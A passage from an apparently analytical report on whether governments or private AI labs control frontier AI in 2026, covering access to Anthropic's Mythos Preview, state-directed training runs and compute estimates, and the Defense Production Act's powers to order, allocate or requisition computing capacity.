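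Governments have long decided who may have dangerous technology, under what security conditions and in which countries. Here a private company chose the first recipients by its own criteria. It consulted the US government, but no law required it to withhold the model or specified which hospitals and utilities to protect first.

### Which governments got access

US government agencies did not get access in any obvious order of need. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in late April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from attack, did not have the model. The National Security Agency was already using it, and a testing center at the Commerce Department was reportedly examining it. CISA got full access in early June, about two months after the launch, but Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar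 say* (2026) reports that the White House had still not told the agency clearly how to use it.

Anthropic may not have been the obstacle. It had briefed CISA on the model's abilities in April, and the agency had lost more than a third of its staff under the Trump administration. The government was also divided over whether to deal with the company. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use and ordered its contractors to remove the company's software from military work. Meanwhile, civilian departments wanted to use the model to check the electric grid and the financial system for weaknesses. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. By the end of April, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), the White House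 was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation.

Foreign governments had a harder time getting access to Mythos. Of eight European cybersecurity authorities that Politico surveyed in April, only Germany's had been in contact with Anthropic, and that contact was limited to talks, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. The European Commission asked for access for weeks without success, while OpenAI offered it a cybersecurity model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Senior Commission officials eventually flew to San Francisco to press their case. Anthropic then decided to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos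 Access* (2026) reports the finance minister's announcement that the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions were in the June 2 group.

Segal had warned that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models in a dispute. The European case was milder because Europe had never had access to Mythos, and Anthropic was not acting alone. It required clearance from Washington before giving any foreign government access, according to Quartz (2026), and Washington had reportedly blocked some earlier attempts to widen the program. The White House also opposed a plan to expand access to about 120 companies in total, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). One reported reason was a shortage of compute, but Anthropic denied any shortage in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic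 problem* (2026) and said that talks about adding participants were continuing. About a month later, it announced the larger expansion. A European ministry that wanted Mythos therefore needed an American company to choose it and the American government not to object.

### AI that helps to build AI

Labs may gain a further advantage by using their models to do AI research. Much of that research is programming, and Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws to a general ability to understand and modify complex software. That ability also helps with writing training code and running experiments. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November 2026 elections that there was growing evidence that AI research and development could be fully automated, and become much faster, as soon as 2027. He cited a new report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what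 AI systems can do, and described Anthropic as already pushing ahead with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

A lab can use an unreleased model to work on its successor. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a state program that advances at the same pace. If the lab's models then double its speed for a year while the state's pace stays the same, the lab makes two years of progress at the old pace while the state makes one, and the lab's lead grows from six months to eighteen. Segal thinks self-improving systems could leave the EU, India, Japan and other middle powers permanently behind. The same would apply to the American government if it depended on whatever models the labs chose to provide.

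The advantage also depends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between serving users and research and development in 2025. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A state that bought just enough chips for one large run would have little left for the experiments researchers need to decide what to train.

Wiblin's claim is a forecast, however, and nobody has publicly shown a sustained doubling of research speed at any lab. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half the total time, and writing an experiment's code faster does not shorten the wait for free chips. The advantage from automation is plausible and could become very large, but it is much less certain than the advantage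 in compute.

Automation might even help some states. A state that stole a model capable of doing research would need to recruit fewer skilled researchers, although it would still need compute for experiments. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American labs, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has, but he presents no evidence of a particular theft.

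### Whether firms lead by permission

A skeptic could accept all these figures and still argue that firms hold the frontier only because governments let them, and the events of 2026 offer considerable support for that view. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the White House resisted a wider release of Mythos Preview, and the June 12 directive led Anthropic to disable two other models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to partners the US government had approved (Fortune, 2026). *The End of the Foundation Model Era* had argued in March that Washington was reasserting its historic role as gatekeeper of strategic technology. On this reading, Anthropic chose the users of Mythos Preview because the US government had not yet decided to choose them itself.

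This is convincing about control but much less so about the ability to build and run models, because each of these measures stopped or narrowed something that a firm had already made. Officials also don't gain a model by holding coercive powers they never use. The agencies that wanted Mythos Preview had to negotiate for it, including with a company that another part of the same government had blacklisted. The March paper itself argues that a government commands an AI capability on its own terms only when it has the weights, and none of these agencies is known to have obtained them.

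The argument also fits the US government far better than others. According to the privacy association IAPP, a European Commission spokesman said the EU would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. Those powers might let the EU compel a company to open a model to European inspectors, but they would not create a European substitute. When the June directive took effect, Fortune (2026) noted that models from France's Mistral, the main European developer, lagged behind American ones.

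Any one firm's control over access may not last long. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A government that one lab turned away could then go to another, as the Commission was already able to do with OpenAI. If a developer published the weights of such a model, any state with enough compute could run it. Without such a release, more competition among labs would give governments a choice of suppliers but leave the models in private hands.

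## Training runs directed by governments

A government could avoid depending on a lab's permission by training its own frontier model. No government has openly done so, but several have commissioned, hosted or paid for smaller training runs. It takes some care to judge how much capability each run gives the state.

### Four questions about a training run

How far a government directs a training run depends on who sets the model's purpose, who supplies the compute, who employs the researchers and who keeps the weights.

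A government sets the purpose if its officials decide what the model should be good at and can change or stop the run. Buying a finished model does not count. The government supplies the compute if it controls the chips rather than merely renting them. It employs the researchers if the people who design and supervise the training work for an agency or a public laboratory, and so would remain if a contractor left. It keeps the weights if it has a copy on its own machines and the right to use it as it likes.

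Even a run that is public in all these respects matters for the frontier only if it is large enough. There is no agreed threshold, but one workable rule is to call a general-purpose model frontier-scale if its training used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run known at the time. Better methods can make up for some missing compute, though probably not for a tenfold shortage.

Most government AI projects fall well short of a frontier training run. An agency that fine-tunes a firm's model adjusts finished weights with a comparatively small amount of its own data. The result may be excellent at the agency's work, but nearly all of its ability came from the firm's original run, and the agency will need the firm again when the model is out of date. A national-language model can be entirely public and still be far too small to count as frontier. Research grants for using AI in fields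 such as fusion or crop genetics often produce no general-purpose model.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump started the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, to connect federal scientific data to supercomputers that can support large-scale model training. It calls for scientific models in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, but does not require a general-purpose model to rival those of private AI firms. The work also depends on how much money Congress appropriates.

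In its first year, the mission mostly gave scientists access to models that firms had already made. The department presented its computing platform in a recorded video in July 2026. The platform includes a gateway where researchers can choose a frontier model and start work without waiting for procurement, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. In October, companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. These gifts provide only access, and they make public science more dependent on the firms.

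The mission's grants also do little to give the government a model. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Twelve of the larger ones share $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. They include a simulated copy of a fusion device and an assistant for tuning an isotope separator. Some will train specialized models, but the teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and give the government only the right to use them, MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports. A presidential order of September 29, 2026, told agencies to use the phrase "super intelligence" for everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*,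 so its use in the department's recent announcements does not signal a new capability.

Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific computing, is the closest the Department of Energy has come to directing a training run. The Department of Energy (2026) presents it as the first of a new class of open scientific models. Arcee AI (2026), the company building it, says it will secure the compute, prepare the data, train the model and release it. Scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed material, define research tasks and judge the model's work. The government therefore helps set the model's purpose, but it supplies neither the compute nor the people who run the training. Its access to the weights won't be exclusive, because anyone will be able to download them.

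The Department of Energy's reason for wanting open weights may matter more than this particular model. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that its laboratories may need to run a model on their own infrastructure, preserve one version for years and avoid permanent dependence on an outside service. A civilian science agency is thus arguing for having its own copy of a model. However, Genesis-Science-1 will probably be far below the frontier. Arcee's largest earlier model, with 400 billion parameters (weights), cost about $20 million to build, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). The announcements don't give the new model's training compute, and there was no known release by late November 2026.

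The Department of Energy has its own researchers. Its fact sheet on the Genesis Mission's models team describes staff from all 17 laboratories developing a shared library of models and agents in close cooperation with industry. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research*, the first product of the related ModCon program was a package of guidance for AI coding tools, released in October 2026.

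In December 2025, the Department of Energy asked for comments on a more ambitious idea, a public-private consortium that would use the department's scientific data to develop "self-improving AI models for science and engineering". STM's *DOE asks for input on AI model development* notes that the request was formally separate from the Genesis Mission and sought views on what intellectual property rights the government, the laboratories and the developers should each have. A consortium that trained large models and left the weights with the laboratories would be a much bigger step than the grants, but the request for comments does not commit anyone to forming one.

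### Training on classified data

The Pentagon has reportedly planned to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data in secure facilities. The Pentagon would set the purpose and provide the data, and the companies would provide the original model and most of the expertise. This is fine-tuning, or at most a continuation of a company's own training run, so it would not show that the government could build a frontier model.

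Training a model on classified data could change who keeps its weights. The model can memorize some of the secrets and repeat them to anyone who asks the right question. The company could not safely offer that version to its other customers, and officials would have good reason to insist that every copy stay on classified machines. The Pentagon would then possess the model, rather than only have access to it, if the contract let it keep using the model after a dispute with the company.

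If the US government secretly trained a frontier model with its own staff, the most obvious agency to do it would be the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, writes that the agency will focus on classified AI development and advanced model capabilities. That could describe anything from a weapons simulation to a large general-purpose model, so it is weak evidence of a frontier run.

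### A public model from Switzerland

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025. Public employees trained the model on a public supercomputer and published the weights. The goal was an open, well-documented model that covers many languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. The universities chose that goal without an order from a ministry, but in other respects Apertus comes closer than Genesis-Science-1 to a training run that a state could repeat without a private firm.

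The training run for Apertus was too small to count as a frontier run. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, and then by six. They use six because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model predicts a token and four more when the software works out the correction. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years before Apertus, took about 2 × 10²⁵.

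A run of this size is possible without a state. In September 2026 the open research project Marin began training a model on computing capacity donated by a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). By the same formula, training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A state that trains a model of this kind shows that it employs competent people, but a project with privately donated computing capacity can achieve nearly as much.

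### How long a state run would take

Suppose a government had 100,000 chips, each able to perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is Nvidia's published rate for its B200 chip in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, without the shortcut for sparse data that doubles the advertised figure. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that 40 percent of this capacity does useful work:

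100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

In September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates was 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The government's machine would need about 64 days for a run of that size. There appear to be no public estimates for the closed models of 2026, which may well have used more. The table shows how long the same machine would need for runs of other sizes. The 2030 figure is a projection from *Domestic frontier AI regulation* and assumes that compute keeps growing as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

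| Run | Operations | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 hours |
| Apertus, larger version | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 days |
| Largest published estimate, September 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 64 days |
| Possible run in 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 70 years |

A rich government could afford the 64-day run. It would take about 154 million chip-hours, which would cost about $460 million at an illustrative rent of $3 per chip-hour. The Senate's draft budget would allow about $467.8 million for all Genesis Mission work in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Renting the compute for one run the size of 2025's largest would therefore use nearly all of the program's money for the year. Buying the chips would cost several times as much as renting them.

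The money would not buy the knowledge of what to run. Researchers have to choose and clean the data, design the model, keep 100,000 chips working together while some fail every day, and then train the finished network to reason and use tools. They learn how to do most of this from experiments. If the final run accounted for only a quarter of the computing they needed, and experiments for the rest, the machine would be busy for more than eight months instead of 64 days, and a less experienced team would waste more of that time.

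Some of the knowledge is public. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and its researchers predicted their model's benchmark score before pretraining was complete. A government could hire people who learned from projects like this. But they would be used to runs about one two-hundredth the size of the largest in the table's 2025 estimate, and would probably need a few expensive attempts before they matched a lab.

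### Proposals for a single project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive work. The same year, Aschenbrenner forecast a government AGI project in 2027 or 2028 in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought no startup could protect AGI from foreign spies or be trusted to command it.

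*Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes an allied partnership that would grow in stages. Governments would agree on a pilot project, carry it out, increase their investment if it went well, bring in the remaining private projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Cost is an important part of the case for the partnership. A training run of the size projected for 2030 would need tens of millions of chips like the H100, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper considers this beyond the means of almost any company, but that argument has weakened as companies' own stocks of chips have grown.

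Security is a better reason for governments to direct training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that, without government help, firms may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. She takes no position on whether a central project is likely or desirable, and focuses on making one less dangerous if it happens. But intelligence agencies could help private labs guard their weights without taking over the training, so the finding supports government protection more clearly than it supports a single project.

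Critics worry first that a government project would struggle to attract and keep researchers. Many leading researchers own shares in their labs and can easily find other work. Some are foreign citizens, and some would refuse to work for a military program. The allied partnership could avoid many of these problems by leaving researchers on the companies' payrolls, but the state would then still depend on the firms for the people who can build the next model, and may gain little capability of its own.

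The second worry is speed. Labs are only months apart, so a merger that took a year to settle buildings, clearances and contracts could use up the American lead. The Genesis Mission gives mixed evidence on this. It chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals within a year, which is quick for a public program. But its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that a shortage of money was holding it back, and both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. People who think frontier development is too fast may see slowness as an advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse would deliberately slow development with formal checkpoints at which staff must show that the next stage is safe.

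Concentrated power is the objection to a national project that good management is least likely to remove. A government with the only frontier model, and the authority to forbid others, could use it against its opponents at home. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad political outcome as high under a US national project and medium if private firms continue much as they are. They rate the risk of misuse as low under the project and high under private development, because a single developer can keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. These ratings are the judgment of two researchers who favor a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs. Such a board could restrain a project's managers, but it would probably do less to restrain a president who already had the model, so Congress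 would have to create it before the project succeeded.

A national project could also frighten a rival into racing harder, stealing the weights or attacking the data centers. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in this scenario and medium under private development. China might respond in the same way to a private American lab that was about to gain a decisive advantage, since it has little reason to believe that the lab would keep its model from the Pentagon. But a declared national project adds an official aim of gaining that advantage first. The allied partnership leaves agreements with adversaries to its last stage, when a rival may have spent years preparing for the worst. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project itself start work on ways to verify an international agreement and keep open the option of giving up the race.

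### Where this signpost stands

Government-directed frontier training is at "latent" on the five-step scale and has never publicly risen above it. The Genesis Mission has an order, a platform and a budget, but no plan for a general-purpose frontier model. Public institutions trained Apertus, a smaller model, and Chinese state laboratories also train smaller models, but even a dozen more runs of that size would not raise the grade.

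The next event to watch is the American budget for fiscal 2027. The stopgap law that funds the Energy Department expires on December 11, 2026. An increase in funding for grants or for access to firms' models, however large, would not change the grade. Funding for the department's own staff to train a general-purpose model on machines it controls would be the first real preparation for a state-directed training run.

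## Compulsory orders and requisition of computing capacity

A government without a big enough data center could try to get computing capacity from firms, whether or not they want to sell. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. The Act gives the president considerable power over which customers firms serve first, but it no longer lets him take their property.

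### What the Act allows

The original Defense Production Act had seven titles. Title II let the president requisition property, and three others dealt with prices and wages, labor disputes, and credit. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let these four expire in 1953 and renewed only Titles I, III and VII.

Under Title I, the president can compel a firm to accept a defense order that it is able to fill, and to put that order ahead of its other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them and on what conditions.

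Under Title III, the government can support industries that matter to national defense with loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The president generally has to sign a determination first, and no firm has to take the money.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from firms. It also lets competing firms make voluntary agreements with the government, with some protection from antitrust suits. In June 2026 Trump authorized the defense secretary to use this power for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI labs could use a similar agreement to share security information or plan safety tests together, but no lab would have to join.

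Applied to AI chips, the two Title I powers and the lost power of requisition would leave the government with quite different things.

| Measure | What the government does | Who has the chips afterwards | Basis in the Act in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated order | Pays for a good or service and goes to the front of the queue | The firm, if the order is for their use | Title I |
| Allocation | Decides which customers get a scarce good, and how much | Whichever customers the government favors | Title I |
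| Requisition | Takes the asset and owes compensation | The government | None since 1953 |

Defense agencies routinely use rated orders, including for software and IT services. But the government has barely used its allocation power since it rationed copper and aluminum during the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, whom Rozenshtein (2026) cites in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise cause appreciable hardship. Advanced AI chips could probably meet that test in a shortage.

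### A month of a cloud company's chips

If the Pentagon wanted 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 30 days from a cloud company that had 100,000 of them, all rented out, it could place a compulsory order under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Presidents have delegated the Title I power over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department, which lets the Pentagon put priority ratings on its own contracts. A contracting officer would first check that the work belonged to an approved defense program, then send the company a signed order with a rating, a delivery date and a notice that the order is compulsory. Most orders have a DO rating, which puts them ahead of all commercial work. Orders for the most urgent programs have a DX rating, which also puts them ahead of DO orders.

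A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, it may refuse to sell to a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or to supply something it does not normally supply. A company that regularly rents out clusters by the month could not refuse on either ground if the Pentagon offered the usual price. But it could refuse to ship the chips to a military base, or to lend its engineers to design a training run, if it sold no such service. If it could not meet the delivery date, it would have to say so and offer the earliest date it could. The rules also let a firm refuse an order for something it keeps for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, so a lab that owned its chips and never rented them out would have a better argument for refusing than a cloud company. Willfully disobeying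 a valid order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

At the illustrative rent of $3 per chip-hour, the Pentagon would pay $108 million for the month. The company couldn't charge the Pentagon more than it charges comparable customers.

The displaced customers would bear much of the loss. A lab renting those chips would have to interrupt its training or find others at short notice. It probably could not recover its losses from the cloud company, because the Act protects firms from damages for complying with an order. In 1976 a federal appeals court set aside an award that Eastern Air Lines had won against McDonnell Douglas for late aircraft, because military production for Vietnam had contributed to the delays. The government would be unlikely to compensate the lab either. In the First World War the government took a steel company's entire 1918 output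 of plate, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel but not the contract.

At 40 percent utilization, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the month. That is nearly a quarter of the compute used in the largest training run in the published estimates of September 2025, so a single rated order could supply enough compute for a frontier-scale run by the one-tenth rule. But the Pentagon would still need researchers to plan the run, and the chips would go back to commercial customers when the order ended.

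### The reporting duty of 2023

As far as the public record shows, the only power in the Act that an administration has used specifically on frontier labs is the power to demand information. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests, who held the weights and how they protected them. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 45,000 B200 chips at full speed, had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

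By the end of January 2024, the White House said it was using the Act to compel these reports. That September, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their current work and plans for the next six months. The bureau had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

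Critics had objected that Title VII was meant for surveys of the defense industry, and that a standing duty to report amounted to regulating AI without a vote in Congress. Supporters could point to the broad wording of the statute's power to collect information and to the military uses of the models. No court settled the question. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the statute, so a later president could try to require them again.

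### Whether the Act can change a model

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon banned using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted the bans removed. Some experts told the Associated Press that this use of the Act would be unprecedented. The legal argument depends on whether the government wanted the existing Claude on new terms or a retrained Claude that would no longer refuse certain tasks.

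The government has a fairly good case for changing the terms of use. Claude without its usage bans would have the same weights and abilities, so officials could say they were ordering an existing product. Title I of the Defense Production Act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which arguably covers a condition that the buyer may use the model for any lawful purpose. The regulations let a firm insist on its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

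Anthropic's best argument is that its limits are part of the service. On this view, the government would be demanding a new product, because Anthropic offers no customer a Claude that may select targets without human control. The Pentagon also accepted the limits when it signed the contract, which makes it harder to argue that they were invented to defeat a defense order. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

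Retraining is much harder to justify. The government could argue that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, and that retraining Claude qualifies. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, already interpret the Act as letting them order products a company does not ordinarily make. The government would also have a stronger legal position than the FBI had in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion.

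Baker counters that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make firms accept orders for products they do not supply. His argument is supported by the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when officials claim vast power from ambiguous words. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A lab could also argue under the First Amendment that its training decisions are editorial choices, and that forced retraining makes it express values it rejects. Courts have not decided whether training a model counts as speech, so the lab's statutory argument is stronger than its constitutional one.

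The easier demand also poses a practical difficulty. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines a government that gets the contract terms it wants but finds that the model still refuses tasks, because the refusals are in its weights. Officials would then need the model retrained after all, and they would struggle to specify in an order exactly what the new model should do. The government eventually gets its version, but leading researchers resign, investors are alarmed and the lab falls behind the frontier. This is a thought experiment about one reluctant lab, and the real dispute provides little evidence for it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, soon after the threat, though most of the work on that model must have been done earlier.

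A government doesn't have to win in court for a threat to work. Baker notes that having a power available can give officials enough leverage to get what they want by consultation. Other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but Anthropic held out. Lawfare reports that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The designation weakened the government's legal position, since it would have had to tell a judge that Claude was both essential to national defense and too risky for its contractors to use.

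Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, call the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That seems too strong for an order nobody issued. The June 12 directive to Anthropic fits the description better because it took effect.

### Money for the grid

The administration has been much readier to spend money under Title III than to issue orders under Title I. In April 2026 Trump signed determinations for energy projects, including natural gas and power-grid equipment. On October 22 he added petroleum production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A 2025 law had provided $1 billion for energy projects under the Act. Some of the Act's money went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to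 GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

This spending probably strengthens firms more than it strengthens the state. AI data centers need a lot of electricity, and a shortage of transformers or gas can delay one for years. If a federal subsidy helps a manufacturer build more transformers, a utility can connect a private data center sooner. The lab that rents the data center then has more compute, but the government gets neither the chips nor a right to use them. The public may still benefit from a more reliable grid, and military bases need transformers too. The spending would shift the balance toward the state only if it came with conditions, such as a share of the new power for government data centers.

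Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes presidents of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. The Cato Institute, which published the essay, generally opposes such subsidies, but the recent spending fits that description. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal 2027, more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion Congress has provided since fiscal 2020. The Congressional Research Service singles out chemicals, strategic materials and munitions. The whole request equals only about a tenth of private American investment in AI in 2025.

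### Taking the machines

To take a firm's chips outright, a president would need authority from some other law. President Truman relied on no statute in April 1952 when he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened production during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, one of them Title II of the Defense Production Act, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. Title II was no longer in force a year later, so a president who seized data centers today would have even less statutory support than Truman had.

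Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Opponents of a seizure would say that Congress showed its will by letting the requisition power expire in 1953. The government could reply that Congress was then winding down a wartime economy and expressed no view about later emergencies.

Declaring a national emergency only activates powers that Congress has written into particular statutes, so it would not be enough to requisition computing capacity. The best known of these statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, mainly covers foreign property and transactions. A section of the Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but it is doubtful that these facilities include a cluster training an AI model.

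The other seizure law in the steel case, a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. However, it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. Computing time is a service, so the government would have to persuade a court that the law covers it. The government would have a better case if it ordered finished chips from a factory.

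Eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, also requires authority from Congress. Federal officials have long had general authority to condemn land and buildings for approved public purposes, so a data center's site is easier to take than the machines inside it. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation, usually the market value. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 2015 case about raisins that the clause protects movable property as well as land. In 1984 the Court held that trade secrets can be property too, so a lab whose weights the government copied would have a strong claim for payment.

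The clause makes a seizure expensive but doesn't forbid it. At an illustrative $40,000 each, the 50,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $2 billion to take, compared with $108 million to use for a month. Taking a whole lab would cost far more. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion when Hegseth made his threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). A government with legal authority could often take the property first and argue about the price later. A frightened Congress could grant that authority in a few days, so the steel case restrains a president acting alone more than it restrains the American state as a whole.

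### The December deadline

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, including the power to issue rated orders. The temporary sections lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived them in November until January 30, 2026, then extended them to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the draft text for part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the expiration date to December 11. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A few sections of the Act are permanent, including those on voluntary agreements and protection from damages.

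A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031, and confine the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit would be modest, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency. The committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, seven weeks after the threat to Anthropic. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed the same expiry date without the limit.

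The threat may affect the Act's renewal. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, so if the present Congress passes only another short extension, they could ask for explicit limits on using Title I to change AI models.

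Compulsory orders to frontier labs reached "threatened" on the five-step scale in February 2026 and now stand at "latent." Requisition of computing capacity has never publicly risen above "latent," and even that grade depends on old statutes that may not cover it. The next event to watch is the vote on renewing Title I before December 11. If Title I lapses, orders under the Act would fall below "latent" until Congress restored it. After a renewal, a first rated order for a cloud company's AI chips would raise the grade to "used once," but the order would be weak evidence of a shift if the chips only ran ordinary military software. An order that gave the chips to government researchers for a large training run would be much stronger evidence.

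## Whether national security contracts give governments the capability

Governments rarely have to compel frontier labs to work with them, because most labs are willing to sell. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret cloud for American intelligence agencies in May 2024, and defense agencies have since used frontier models on classified networks. One test of whether these agreements give the state possession of the technology is what the agency would still have after its contract ended.

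### What a contract normally buys

An agency that buys a frontier model for classified work usually gets a fixed-term license, hosting on a classified network, and help from the firm's engineers. The model runs on machines in a secure facility cut off from the public internet, so the facility holds a copy of the weights. But a cloud company often operates the machines, and the license determines who may use the copy and for what.

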